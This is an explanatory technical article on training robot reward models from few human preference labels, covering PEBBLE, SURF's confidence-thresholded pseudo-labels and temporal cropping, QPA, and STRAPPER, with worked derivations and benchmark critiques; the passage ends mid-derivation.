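# Training robot reward models from few human preference labels with pseudo-labels and data augmentation

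## Learning a robot's reward from comparisons of short clips

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a robot from comparisons. A person watches two short clips of the robot's behaviour and picks the better one, and a computer uses many such choices to estimate what the person wants. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, a formula that gives a number to each state of the robot and each action it takes. Trial and error then adjusts the policy (the network that picks the actions) to make the total of those numbers as large as possible. The preference-based version replaces the formula with the comparisons. Comparing clips takes human time, and one way to reduce it is to also train on pairs that nobody has judged.

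The reward formula is hard to write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but nobody knows exactly which function. Some tasks also need extra sensors. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) cites engineers who fitted accelerometers to detect a door opening and thermal cameras to detect pouring. A formula that looks right can also reward the wrong behavior. In the *PEBBLE* experiments, the Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, earned the maximum score under the standard reward while walking on one leg. After 200 comparisons from a human trainer (one of the paper's authors), it walked on both.

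People can more easily say which of two clips is better than give a demonstration or a numerical rating. Few people can demonstrate a movement for a machine with many joints and a body unlike their own, and people find it hard to give consistent ratings.

### The loop, and the formula at its centre

Christiano and colleagues built the loop that nearly all later work keeps:

1. The robot acts under its current policy, and the computer stores the states and actions.
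2. The computer cuts two segments from that record, and a teacher picks the better one or calls them equal.
3. Training adjusts a reward model, a network that gives each state and action a number, to fit all the answers so far.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy to collect more of the predicted reward, and the robot acts again.

Their clips lasted one to two seconds, and the contractors who judged them took three to five seconds per answer. The contractors saw less than 1% of what the robot did, and the reward model scored the rest.

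The teacher's answer concerns two whole segments, while the policy needs a number at every step. The Bradley-Terry model, an old formula for ranking things by paired comparisons, connects the two. Let R(A) be the sum of the predicted rewards over segment A, and R(B) the same for segment B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

Suppose the sums are 3 for clip A and 1 for clip B. The probability that the teacher prefers A is e³/(e³ + e¹), or 20.1/22.8, which is 0.88. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

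Training then minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which penalizes the model for giving low probability to the answer the teacher gave:

loss = −[y(A) · log P(A preferred to B) + y(B) · log P(B preferred to A)].

Here y(A) is 1 and y(B) is 0 if the teacher chose A, and both are 0.5 for a tie. In the example, the loss is 0.13 if the teacher chose A and 2.13 if the teacher chose B. The gradient with respect to the gap between the sums is also about seven times larger in the second case, so a surprising answer changes the model much more than an expected one, which is useful if the surprising answer is right.

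The formula depends only on the difference between the two sums. Sums of 103 and 101 also give 0.88, so comparisons of equally long segments cannot fix the zero point of the reward. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the learned reward to an average of zero. Small differences between steps also add up to a large difference between segments. Over 50 steps, an average gap of 0.04 per step becomes a gap of 2, so the model can predict the preference with fairly high confidence even though a single label doesn't show which of the 50 steps were responsible for it.

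### PEBBLE, the usual starting point

At the start of training the robot flails, so a teacher can convey very little by comparing two clips. PEBBLE, an algorithm by Lee, Smith and Abbeel, therefore has the robot explore before the teacher gives any labels. For 10,000 steps the robot earns an artificial reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited, measured by the distance to a near neighbour among the stored states. The first clips the teacher sees then show a range of distinct movements.

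The policy learner is soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, so it can keep learning from old experience. On-policy algorithms need fresh experience for each update and therefore far more robot time. Christiano and colleagues had chosen on-policy learners because the reward model keeps changing during training, which leaves old experience with out-of-date rewards. PEBBLE addresses this by recalculating the reward of every stored step after each update of the reward model.

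Lee and colleagues tested these parts on Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot, with 1,400 labels. Relabeling improved the result considerably, and exploration improved it further. With the same number of labels, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward on three walking and running tasks. They also chose which pairs to ask about, favouring those where several reward models disagreed or the prediction was close to even. This helped on Quadruped but made little difference on the easier robots.

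Later online methods have mostly changed parts of this procedure. *SENIOR* (2025), for example, selects pairs of clips whose motions are easy to tell apart and uses the preferences collected so far to guide exploration, but it keeps the feedback sessions, reward fitting and policy learning.

### Online and offline learning

All of this is online learning, in which the robot keeps collecting data while the teacher answers. In offline learning, the data are fixed beforehand and the robot does not move during training. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) cut segments from an existing dataset and asked for labels on the pairs their reward models disagreed on most. They then used the fitted model to assign a reward to every step in the dataset and ran an offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the result. With one author's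 labels, a simulated point robot learned to circle a maze counter-clockwise from recordings that contained no complete lap.

Offline learning is safer because no half-trained policy controls a real robot, but the teacher can only judge behaviour already in the dataset. This removes a form of correction available online, where a policy that exploits a flaw in the reward model behaves oddly in the next clips and the teacher can mark that behaviour down. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback during training prevented such exploitation.

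### Test beds and the scripted teacher

Most of the evidence comes from three collections of simulated tasks. The DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl) supplies the locomotion tasks, which use Walker, Quadruped and Cheetah, a robot that runs in two dimensions. Meta-World has 50 manipulation tasks for a simulated Sawyer arm, such as closing a drawer, pressing a button or opening a window. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) documents that Meta-World's maintainers replaced the original reward functions with a second set. Researchers kept comparing results across the two, even though the reward per step in the pick-and-place task peaks at about 1,200 in the old version and at 10 in the new one.

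*D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) is the standard collection of datasets for offline learning, and *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) still uses it. D4RL's datasets typically contain a million steps, and their names describe where the data came from. "Medium" data come from a policy whose training stopped early, "medium-replay" data are everything the robot did while training to that level, and "medium-expert" data mix expert and worse behaviour equally. The robots include the one-legged Hopper, a 24-joint hand that hammers nails and twirls pens, and a Franka arm in a kitchen.

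A poor reward model can still lead to a good score on D4RL. Shin and colleagues replaced every true reward with the dataset average, and the score on Hopper's medium data went from 1,152 to 1,193. Setting every reward to zero still gave 964. In a medium-sized maze, by contrast, the true reward gave 135 and a zero reward gave 35. These are averages over only three runs with one learning algorithm, but the difference between the two kinds of task is far too large to be due to chance. Where the data already show competent behaviour, an offline algorithm can do well by staying close to them, whatever the reward. Hopper results are therefore weak evidence for any method of reward learning, and maze results are better evidence.

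In most experiments on these test beds, the labels come from a scripted teacher rather than a person. This program adds up the simulator's true reward over each segment and prefers the segment with the larger sum. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) give two reasons for using one in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based methods. Human labels are too slow to collect for the many repeated runs that a fair comparison needs, and with people there is no true reward against which to score the outcome. They also call a scripted teacher that never makes mistakes unrealistic, and they built variants that do make them.

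Even setting errors aside, the scripted teacher is a favourable test case because its answers follow exactly from a sum of per-step rewards, the form that the reward model assumes. Its labels also reproduce any faults in the reward function used to generate them. A scripted teacher for Walker would give the one-legged gait the highest rating, and a method that learned the gait from those labels would be counted as successful.

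### How many labels

The label budget is the total number of answers a method may use. Budgets vary by more than a factor of a thousand, depending on the task and on what the experimenters wanted to show. The lower budgets for DMControl and Meta-World come from *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022), which added unlabeled pairs to PEBBLE. The last column converts labels into human time at four seconds per answer, the middle of the range for Christiano's contractors, and leaves out waiting and breaks.

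| Work | Task | Teacher | Labels | Answering time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Simulated robots | People | 700 | 47 minutes |
| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE | DMControl | Scripted | 400–1,400 | 27–93 minutes |
| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE | Meta-World | Scripted | 2,500–50,000 | 3–56 hours |
| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE | New behaviours, e.g. a backflip | People | 50–200 | 3–13 minutes |
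| Park and colleagues | DMControl | Scripted | 100–1,000 | 7–67 minutes |
| Park and colleagues | Meta-World | Scripted | 400–10,000 | 0.5–11 hours |
| Shin and colleagues | Small maze, offline | Scripted | 15 | 1 minute |

Researchers want to use fewer labels because of budgets like those in the Meta-World rows. A scripted teacher can answer 50,000 questions without human effort, but a person would need more than a working week to answer that many for one task. Park and colleagues describe their DMControl budgets as a few minutes of human time, which is about right for 100 labels but too low for 1,000.

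### What unlabeled pairs can add

Pairs of segments are much easier to get than labels. In PEBBLE's DMControl experiments, the teacher answered at most 140 questions per session, and the robot took 20,000 steps between sessions. Those steps contain 400 separate segments of 50 steps, which make 79,800 possible pairs. The robot had to take the steps anyway to train its policy, and they are already stored, so an extra pair takes only some computing time. A million-step offline dataset holds about 200 million pairs by the same count. These pairs overlap heavily in content because they recombine the same segments, and none of them is labeled.

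Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. *DoubleMatch* (2022) traces the field back to the 1960s. It always relies on an assumption that links the unlabeled data to the labels, usually that similar inputs should have similar labels. Three ideas from the field recur in the work on robots.

- **Pseudo-labels.** The model predicts an answer for an unlabeled example, and training treats the likeliest answer as if a teacher had given it. Usually this happens only above a confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, the pair with sums 3 and 1 would drop out, because its probability is 0.88.
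- **Entropy minimization.** Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is: 1 bit for an even split, 0.53 bits for 0.88, zero for certainty. Training pushes predictions on unlabeled data towards certainty, on the view that most examples do have a definite answer. Pseudo-labels have this effect as a by-product, since they turn a prediction of 0.96 into a target of 1.
- **Consistency regularization.** Training penalizes the model for giving different outputs for an input and a slightly altered copy of it. No one needs to know the right answer, only that the alteration should not change it.

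*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) combines pseudo-labels with data augmentation to train an image classifier on both labeled and unlabeled pictures. It alters each unlabeled picture slightly, by flipping or shifting it, and the model predicts the class of the altered copy. If the top probability reaches 0.95, that class becomes the pseudo-label. FixMatch then distorts the same picture heavily and trains the model to predict the pseudo-label for the distorted version. The loss for this step is added to the ordinary loss on the labeled pictures. Few predictions pass the threshold early in training, so the unlabeled pictures come in gradually, starting with the easy ones.

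Combining the two methods worked far better than using either alone. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Sohn and colleagues trained with 250 labels and got an error rate of 50% from pseudo-labels alone, 54% from a basic consistency method and 5% from FixMatch. With 40 labels, four per class, FixMatch still classified 88.6% of the pictures correctly. But its accuracy depended more on which pictures were labeled, with the spread across different draws growing from 0.3 to 3.4 percentage points.

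SURF applies this method to reward learning. It uses pairs of segments instead of pictures, two possible answers instead of ten classes, and shorter cuts from the same segments instead of distorted copies.

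## Confident pseudo-labels and temporal cropping, step by step

SURF, by Park and colleagues, changes how PEBBLE fits the reward model but keeps its exploration, relabeling and policy learner. Researchers can make the same change to other preference-based methods. In Walker-walk, one of the paper's tasks, a two-legged robot has to learn to walk from 100 labels. The teacher labels ten pairs of segments in each feedback session. The program chooses them by drawing 100 pairs at random and keeping the ten on which its three reward networks disagree most. It also draws 1,000 pairs at random and leaves them unlabeled. The teacher therefore labels pairs that are hard to predict, while the unlabeled pairs are a random sample of the robot's past behaviour and include easy ones.

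Training the reward model then repeats these steps many times:

1. Draw a batch of labeled pairs, and four unlabeled pairs for each labeled one.
2. For each unlabeled pair, use the current reward model to compute the probability that A beats B. If it is above one half, the pseudo-label is A. Otherwise it is B.
3. Drop the unlabeled pairs whose likelier answer has a probability below the confidence threshold.
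4. Cut a shorter stretch from each segment of the remaining pairs, labeled and unlabeled, and keep each pair's label.
5. Compute the loss on the shortened pairs and adjust the reward model to reduce it.

The model predicts the pseudo-labels again at each update, so a pair below the threshold now can pass later, and a pseudo-label can reverse if new labels from the teacher change the model. The teacher may label two segments as equal, but a pseudo-label always favors one of them, and the threshold then removes the pairs where the choice was close.

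### The joint loss and its settings

The loss adds a term for the unlabeled pairs to the usual one:

loss = L(labeled pair, teacher's answer) + λ · m · L(unlabeled pair, pseudo-label).

L is the same cross-entropy loss as before. The factor m is 1 if the model's confidence in the pseudo-label exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. The loss weight λ sets how much the pseudo-labels count relative to the teacher's labels.

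As written, the formula averages over labeled and unlabeled pairs separately, so drawing four unlabeled pairs for each labeled one does not give the pseudo-labels four times the influence. Park and colleagues draw more unlabeled pairs because the confidence threshold discards some of them.

When the program read the robot's state directly, λ was fixed at 1 and the ratio at four. The threshold was 0.999 for Cheetah and two Meta-World tasks (opening a window and sweeping an object into a hole), and 0.99 for everything else. In each session, the program drew 100 times as many unlabeled pairs as labeled ones if the total budget was under 1,000 labels, and 10 times as many if it was larger. These numbers were chosen to save computing time.

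### What a threshold means in reward

A threshold of 0.99 sounds strict, but it is easier to judge as a difference in reward. Write g for the gap between the two sums, R(A) − R(B). Dividing the top and bottom of the Bradley-Terry formula by exp R(A) gives

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)),

where p is the probability that the teacher prefers A. Solving for the gap gives g = ln(p / (1 − p)).

| Confidence threshold | Gap between the sums | Average gap per step, over 50 steps |
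|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.14 |

SURF's reward networks end in a tanh function, which keeps every predicted reward between −1 and 1, so the rewards of two steps can differ by up to 2. An average difference of 0.14 per step, 7% of that maximum, is enough for 99.9% confidence over 50 steps. A model that has learned to distinguish walking from lying on the floor should easily exceed the threshold on a pair with one segment of each. The threshold mostly removes pairs whose two segments are similar in quality.

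Because the outputs are limited, one step can add at most 2 to the gap. The two segments therefore have to differ in at least three steps for the pair to pass a threshold of 0.99, and in at least four to pass 0.999.

The model's confidence can also grow without new labels from the teacher. The loss on a labeled pair keeps falling as its gap widens, so training keeps widening the gap even after the model predicts the right winner. The gaps of similar unlabeled pairs widen too, and some of these pairs will pass the threshold later in the same session.

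Park and colleagues don't say how to combine the three networks' predictions when the program assigns pseudo-labels, and the choice can affect which pairs get labeled. Suppose two networks give A a probability of 0.999 and the third gives 0.6. If each network labels pairs for itself, this pair passes a threshold of 0.99 for two of them and fails for the third. If the program averages the three probabilities, it gets 0.87 and drops the pair. If it averages the reward gaps instead, it gets 4.74, which corresponds to a probability of 0.991, and the pair passes. Averaging probabilities is the most cautious of these rules, because one doubtful network is enough to block a label.

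### How hard a pseudo-label pushes

The slope of the loss with respect to the gap shows how strongly each label changes the model. If the label is A, the loss is −ln p, which equals ln(1 + exp(−g)). Its derivative with respect to g is

−exp(−g) / (1 + exp(−g)) = −(1 − p).

If the label is B, the loss is −ln(1 − p), or ln(1 + exp(g)), and the derivative is

exp(g) / (1 + exp(g)) = p.

In both cases the slope is p − y, where y is 1 if the label is A and 0 if it is B. Training moves the gap in the opposite direction to the slope, so a label for A shifts the gap towards A in proportion to 1 − p, and a label for B shifts it towards B in proportion to p.

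If the model gives A a probability of 0.99, the pseudo-label is A, and its gradient with respect to the score difference between A and B has a size of 0.01. A human label of B for the same pair would produce a gradient of size 0.99 in the opposite direction. It would take 99 such pseudo-labels to balance that one human label, assuming they all act on the same network weights. For pseudo-labels exactly at a threshold of 0.999, it would take 999.

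This gives some protection against mistakes. Raising the threshold lets fewer wrong pseudo-labels through, and each one that gets through changes the reward model less. But a correct pseudo-label changes the model no more than a wrong one of equal confidence, so it isn't obvious why these pairs help at all. One of the paper's reviewers asked why training on such high-confidence pairs would improve the result so much when their loss is already very small, according to *PbRL*, a reader's notes in Chinese on the paper and its peer review. The reply, as the notes give it, was that high thresholds are well established in semi-supervised learning, which is true but doesn't explain the mechanism.

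Pseudo-labels can still affect training, partly because the gradients from human labels also shrink. The 99-to-1 ratio holds only when a human label contradicts the model. Once the model agrees with a human label at 0.99, that label's gradient with respect to the logit is also 0.01. A network with three layers of 256 units can probably fit 100 labels closely within a session, and from then on each pseudo-label has about as much effect as a human label. SURF also trains with Adam, which scales its updates to the recent size of the gradients, so small gradients in a consistent direction can still move the weights after the large ones have shrunk.

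Cropping after labeling strengthens the training signal, because the model assigns the pseudo-label to the full pair but computes the loss on the cropped pair, where it may be much less sure. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 more reward per step for A than for B during the last 12 of 60 steps, and equal rewards before that. The gap in total reward is 6, which gives a confidence in A of 0.998. Keeping only the first 45 steps of each segment removes A's lead, so the probability of A falls to 0.5. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap then has a magnitude of 0.5, about 200 times as large as on the full pair. The signal grows less when the lead is spread evenly. A gap of 4.60 over 60 steps shrinks to 3.45 over 45 steps, and the gradient's magnitude triples from 0.01 to 0.03.

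So cropping turns a pair that had almost nothing left to teach the model into one it can learn a lot from. The model learns to pick the same winner in the cropped pair as in the full pair. This is consistency regularization, and it teaches the right preference only if the cropped pair really has the same winner.

### How temporal cropping works

To crop a stored pair of 60-step segments, the program picks a random length between 45 and 55 steps and keeps a stretch of that length from each segment. The two stretches must be equally long because the model compares summed rewards, and a longer stretch would collect more reward from its extra steps. The program picks each start point independently, so it might keep steps 2 to 51 of one segment and steps 9 to 58 of the other.

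With eleven possible lengths and independently chosen start points, one labeled pair yields 1,441 different cropped pairs. They contain far less new information than that number suggests, because every crop includes the middle 30 steps of its segment and only the 15 steps at either end can be left out. Shifting the crop also has less effect than shifting a picture does for an image classifier. The reward model scores each step separately and adds up the scores, so a step's position within the segment makes no difference, and cropping changes only which end steps enter the sum. The model has to predict the teacher's answer with different end steps missing, which discourages it from relying on a few steps near the ends.

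Park and colleagues expect that a person would usually give the same answer if the clips were slightly shifted or resized. The size of the alteration depends on which steps the teacher judged, and the paper is unclear about this. Its settings for PEBBLE, which SURF shares, give a segment length of 50, while its settings for SURF give 60 before cropping. According to *PbRL*, the teacher judges 50 steps, and the program stores the pair with five extra steps on each side. This account is second-hand, but it fits both numbers. If it is right, every crop contains at least 40 of the 50 steps the teacher judged, and many crops also contain a few steps the teacher never saw.

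### When a crop makes a label false

Cropping can reverse the correct preference. Suppose segment A earns a true reward of 0.1 on each of its 60 steps, while segment B earns 7 at step 57, counting from 0, and nothing on any other step. If the teacher judges all 60 steps, B wins with a total reward of 7 to A's 6.

If both segments are cropped to 50 steps, the crop of B can start at any of 11 steps, from 0 to 10, and it includes step 57 only if it starts at step 8, 9 or 10. In the other eight cases, B earns nothing and A earns 5, so A should win, but the pair is still labeled B. If all crop lengths from 45 to 55 are equally likely, about 70% of the crops have a false label.

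If the teacher saw only the middle 50 steps, as *PbRL* describes, the opposite error occurs, because a crop can include an event that the teacher didn't see. The event at step 57 lies outside the middle 50 steps, so the teacher prefers A by 5 to 0. Three of the 11 possible 50-step crops include the event, and in those B leads by 7 to 5 although the label is still A. Across all crop lengths, this happens in about 30% of crops.

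In this example, even the correct label on the full pair teaches the model to overrate B's idle steps. Each predicted reward lies between −1 and 1, so the step with the event can contribute at most 2 to B's lead. Predicting B with 99% confidence requires a lead of about 4.6, so the other 2.6 must come from steps where B earned nothing. Crops that miss the event have a stronger effect because they contain only idle steps.

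Human labels could produce similar cases. Someone may prefer clip B to clip A because the robot in A falls over in the last few steps after walking well. A crop of A that ends before the fall shows only good walking but is still labeled as the worse clip, so training lowers the reward for walking well.

The example depends on two segments being close in quality and on a decisive event near the end of one of them. An event in the middle 30 steps survives every crop, and if one robot walks steadily while the other lies still, any crop gives the right answer. Cropping is therefore better suited to steady locomotion than to tasks decided by a brief success or failure. *PbRL* records that a reviewer found the assumption too strong, and that the reply pointed to the success of cropping in computer vision. The analogy is loose, because a slightly cropped photograph of a cat nearly always still shows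 a cat, whereas a cropped segment can lose the event that decided the preference. A more direct test is possible in simulation, where a scripted teacher can judge every crop again without human effort and the changed answers can be counted. Park and colleagues do not report such a count. *STRAPPER* (2023), a later paper on semi-supervised preference learning, disputes the broader idea that similar pairs should get the same answer.

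### Which parts matter

Most of the evidence on SURF's individual parts comes from Walker-walk, using 100 labels from a scripted teacher that makes no mistakes. Each result is an average of five runs. Adding pseudo-labels alone to PEBBLE made the robot learn faster and finish with a higher score. Cropping alone also helped, and the two together did best. The same pattern appeared on two Meta-World tasks, opening a window (400 labels) and hammering a nail (10,000 labels). According to *PbRL*, Park and colleagues added more of these tests after two reviewers asked for more tasks.

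Pseudo-labels improved results on their own, so they can help without temporal cropping. The size of that gain is less certain than the curves suggest, because the commands that Park and colleagues published with their code also give PEBBLE and SURF different values for a setting called reward_update. On Walker-walk, the value is 50 for PEBBLE and 1,000 for SURF. If the setting controls how long the reward model trains after each session, as its name suggests, some of SURF's advantage there may come from longer training. On the hammering task, the values are much closer, at 10 and 20. The paper's lists of settings don't include reward_update.

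The remaining tests on Walker-walk varied one choice at a time. Those for the crop range and the other ways of altering a segment used no pseudo-labels and compared results with PEBBLE.

| Choice | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.999 | Similar, except that 0.95 did worse |
| Unlabeled pairs per labeled pair | 1, 2, 4, 7 | Similar, with a slight drop at 7 |
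| Loss weight λ | 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 | Mattered more than the two settings above |
| Crop range, in steps either way | 2, 5, 10, 20 | All beat no cropping; 20 slightly below 10 |
| Random scaling of the state | Factor from 0.8 to 1.2 | Helped, but less than cropping |
| Random noise added to the state | Standard normal | Hurt |

The threshold of 0.95 came from FixMatch, where it worked well for sorting images into ten classes. Park and colleagues suggest that a choice between two answers needs a higher threshold. This makes sense, since guessing gives a confidence of 0.5 with two answers and only 0.1 with ten.

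They attribute the small drop at seven unlabeled pairs per labeled one to the model beginning to overfit the unlabeled data, but they did not test this separately.

The loss weight, λ, is harder to set. Park and colleagues kept it at 1 for simplicity and say that tuning it would probably improve the results. But when they trained from camera images, they used 0.1 for Walker and Quadruped and 1 for Cheetah. They also drew only one unlabeled pair per labeled pair and, for Walker and Quadruped, narrowed the crops to between 48 and 52 steps out of 54. The best λ thus seems to vary with the robot and with what it senses. In simulation, researchers can try several values and compare the true rewards. Someone teaching a real robot with 100 labels has no true reward to compare, and every extra run needs more robot time and, usually, more labels.

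Cropping may work better than the usual methods of scaling and adding noise because a crop contains only states that really occurred, in their real order. Scaling multiplies all the sensor readings in a segment by one random factor, and noise adds one random vector to every state in the segment. Either can produce states that the robot would never reach, such as joint angles that don't fit the height of its body. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 can turn the readings of a standing robot into those of a fallen one, while the label stays the same. Combining cropping with scaling or noise brought no further improvement.

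Walker-walk is an easy test for cropping because its reward is for standing upright and moving forward, and a walking robot earns that reward on every step. The window and hammer tasks provide better evidence, and their results also support cropping. However, Park and colleagues varied the crop range only on Walker-walk, so it remains unclear how much of a manipulation clip one can safely cut.

### Cropping without pseudo-labels

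*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) keeps SURF's cropping but drops its pseudo-labels. Its method, QPA, mainly changes which behaviour the teacher judges. The teacher judges only the robot's most recent attempts, because labels on behaviour the robot has abandoned do little to improve the current policy. While the teacher is still providing labels, QPA also takes half of the policy learner's training data from those recent attempts.

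For each labeled pair in an update, QPA cuts 20 pairs of snippets, each 35 to 45 steps long, from the 50 steps that the teacher judged. SURF cuts only one pair, but it makes a new cut whenever the labeled pair comes up again, so it also uses many versions over many updates. QPA averages over 20 versions at once, which should make each update depend less on any one cut. QPA's snippets never include steps that the teacher didn't see, but they can miss a decisive event near the end. With a 50-step segment and these lengths, about 70% of the snippets leave out an event on the third-to-last step, as in the example above.

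Hu and colleagues compared 0, 10, 20 and 100 snippet pairs per label on several walking and running tasks. Using 20 usually worked well, and using more did not reliably help. In their tests of QPA's separate parts, cropping improved results in most tasks but not all. Those tasks give the robot reward throughout a clip, so a decisive event near the end of a segment is unlikely to explain the exceptions.

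QPA scored higher on average than SURF in every tested combination of task and label budget, although it used no unlabeled pairs. This shows that SURF's two techniques, pseudo-labeling and cropping, can be used separately. Cropping needs only pairs that a person has already judged and reuses that person's labels, while a pseudo-label is the model's own guess about an unlabeled pair, which no teacher checks. The comparison doesn't show that 20 crops are better than one or that pseudo-labels are useless, because the two methods also differ in which pairs the teacher labels and in how they train the policy.

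## When training on one's own guesses corrects errors and when it spreads them

Training a reward model on pseudo-labels can make it more accurate, even though they only repeat what the model already predicts. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* for data that meet two conditions. Image data plausibly meet them, but pairs of robot clips may not.

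### How a student can beat its labels

The proof concerns two networks. The first trains on the few labeled examples, then assigns a class, called a pseudo-label, to every unlabeled one. The second, called the student, trains to match those pseudo-labels and to assign the same class to an example and any slightly altered copy of it. For robot clips, an example is a pair of segments, its class is "A is better" or "B is better", and the alteration might be a crop.

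The first condition, expansion, means that the examples in each class are connected through their neighbours. Two examples are neighbours if small alterations can make them identical. For any small set of examples from one class, the set's neighbourhood must cover at least c times as much of the class as the set itself. The other condition, separation, means that neighbours rarely differ in class. It requires μ, the share of examples that an allowed alteration can move into another class, to be small.

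Suppose 5% of the pairs in which A is better have the wrong pseudo-label, and c is 4. The wrongly labeled pairs and their neighbours then cover at least 20% of the class, so correctly labeled neighbours make up at least 15% of the class. If a student must give neighbours the same answer, it can answer B throughout this region, contradicting the pseudo-labels on at least 15% of the class, or correctly answer A, contradicting them on only 5%. Answering A therefore fits the pseudo-labels better.

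Wei and colleagues turn this into a bound for the student that best meets both goals:

student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) · pseudo-label error + 2c/(c − 1) · μ.

The bound requires c to be above 3, and fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels in any class may be wrong. With c = 5 and 10% of the pseudo-labels wrong, the student's error is at most 7.5% if μ is 1%. At a μ of 2% the bound is 10%, which is no improvement, and at 5% it is 17.5%. In general, the bound promises an improvement only if

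μ < pseudo-label error · (c − 3)/(2c).

The factor on the right stays below one half however large c is. If 5% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, the proof can therefore guarantee improvement only when μ is below 2.5%. The student may still improve above that level.

Unlike this procedure, *SURF* keeps training the same reward networks and uses only confident pairs. It also tries one random crop at a time, whereas the student in the proof is penalized if any allowed alteration changes its answer. The theorem gives a reason why pseudo-labels and cropping might work together, but its guarantee doesn't apply to *SURF*.

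There must be enough human labels to make the starting model mostly right. With two possible answers, random guessing already gets half of them wrong. *Self-Training* (2022), a survey, describes a related result for linear classifiers, which reach the correct boundary with fewer labels when they also train on their own predictions, under assumptions about the starting point and the amount of unlabeled data.

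### The similarity trap

Kang, He and colleagues (2023) argue in *STRAPPER* that preferences violate separation. In their self-driving example, one clip shows a car driving straight, a second is almost identical except that the car fails to avoid a pedestrian at one step, and a third shows crooked but safe driving. A person prefers straight driving to crooked driving, and crooked driving to the collision. The pairs "straight, crooked" and "collision, crooked" therefore look nearly the same but have opposite labels. Consistency regularization pulls the predictions for the two pairs together, which makes at least one of them worse.

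Kang and colleagues call this the similarity trap. They also note that early in training, a reward model scores the straight clip and the collision clip about equally, so its pseudo-label for that pair is close to a tie. A student trained on that label learns to ignore the one step that matters.

Such pairs surely exist, but separation depends on how common they are. Kang and colleagues report no measurement of μ. They argue that a small change is quite likely to reverse the preference because a segment has far fewer dimensions than an image. This is the weakest step in the argument. Whether a preference reverses depends on how much reward the change can add or remove compared with the reward gap between the two segments, not on the number of dimensions.

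If every step earns a true reward between 0 and 1, cropping k steps from each of two segments changes the gap between their total rewards by at most k. SURF's shortest crops drop 15 of 60 steps, so when the gap is above 15, or 0.25 per step on average, the same segment stays better in every crop. This bound is for the worst case. If each robot earns a steady reward, no crop can reverse the gap. Crops can reverse near-ties more easily, but the confidence threshold removes most of them. Small crops under dense rewards therefore rarely change which segment is better.

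If a fatal collision lowers the reward by 100, leaving it out changes the gap between the clips by 100, which is more than any lead built up over ordinary steps. The confidence threshold doesn't catch the wrong pseudo-label, because a reward model that hasn't learned to recognize the collision is as confident about the collision clip as about the straight one. Cropping has an advantage here because it only compares a pair with cuts of itself, so only an event near either end of a clip can be cut out.

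Part of the problem would remain even without unlabeled data. In SURF's networks, one step can add at most 2 to the gap between two clips, and the straight clip and the collision clip differ in only one step. The gaps for straight over crooked and crooked over collision can therefore sum to at most 2. If each gap is 1, the model gives each correct answer a probability of only 0.73. A labels-only baseline with the same network has the same limit. The limit matters less if the event affects many steps, as when a robot falls and stays down.

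Kang and colleagues' experiments broadly fit the argument. Consistency methods helped in walking tasks but did badly at opening a window and pressing a button, where small errors of position matter more. However, these tests randomly scaled the robot's state by up to 0.5% instead of cropping clips, as SURF and STRAPPER do. For a gripper coordinate of 0.6 metres, that is a shift of up to 3 millimetres, which could be the difference between touching a button and missing it. The labels also came from a scripted teacher, which can't reject a clip over one bad step unless the reward function gives that step a low enough reward. The results are therefore stronger evidence against altering sensor readings in manipulation tasks than for the effect of people rejecting clips over one bad step.

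The objection is strongest where a person would reject a whole clip because of one moment, such as a dropped glass or a collision.

### STRAPPER's loop and the subtracted term

STRAPPER builds on PEBBLE and replaces its reward training with rounds of self-training:

1. Train a labeling model on the teacher's labels.
2. Apply it to the unlabeled pairs and store its predicted probabilities as their labels.
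3. Train a student on the teacher's labels and the stored ones, using altered copies of the segments and an extra term in the loss.
4. Make the student the labeling model for the next round, and use its rewards to train the policy.

The stored labels are soft. If the labeling model gives A a probability of 0.88, the label is 0.88, whereas SURF would round it up to 1 or drop the pair. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is still the prediction minus the label, so it is zero once the student also predicts 0.88. Soft labels therefore don't make a wrong guess more certain, but copying the labeling model's predictions adds no information, so any gain has to come from the rest of the procedure.

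The extra term, peer regularization, is subtracted from the ordinary loss:

loss = average of ℓ(prediction for pair i, label of pair i) − average of ℓ(prediction for pair j, label of pair k).

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, and j and k are two pairs drawn independently from the labeled and pseudo-labeled data. The label of pair k carries no information about pair j, so the subtracted term penalizes the student when its prediction for pair j matches that label. A student that gives every pair the same prediction matches unrelated labels just as well as the right ones, so its total loss is zero, and it can only lower the loss further by distinguishing between pairs.

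A short calculation shows how strong this effect is. The order of the two clips in a pair is arbitrary, so about half of all labels are A. Let p be the predicted probability of A and g the gap between the reward sums, as before. For a pair labeled A, the loss is on average

−ln p − ½ · (−ln p − ln(1 − p)) = −½ · ln(p/(1 − p)) = −g/2.

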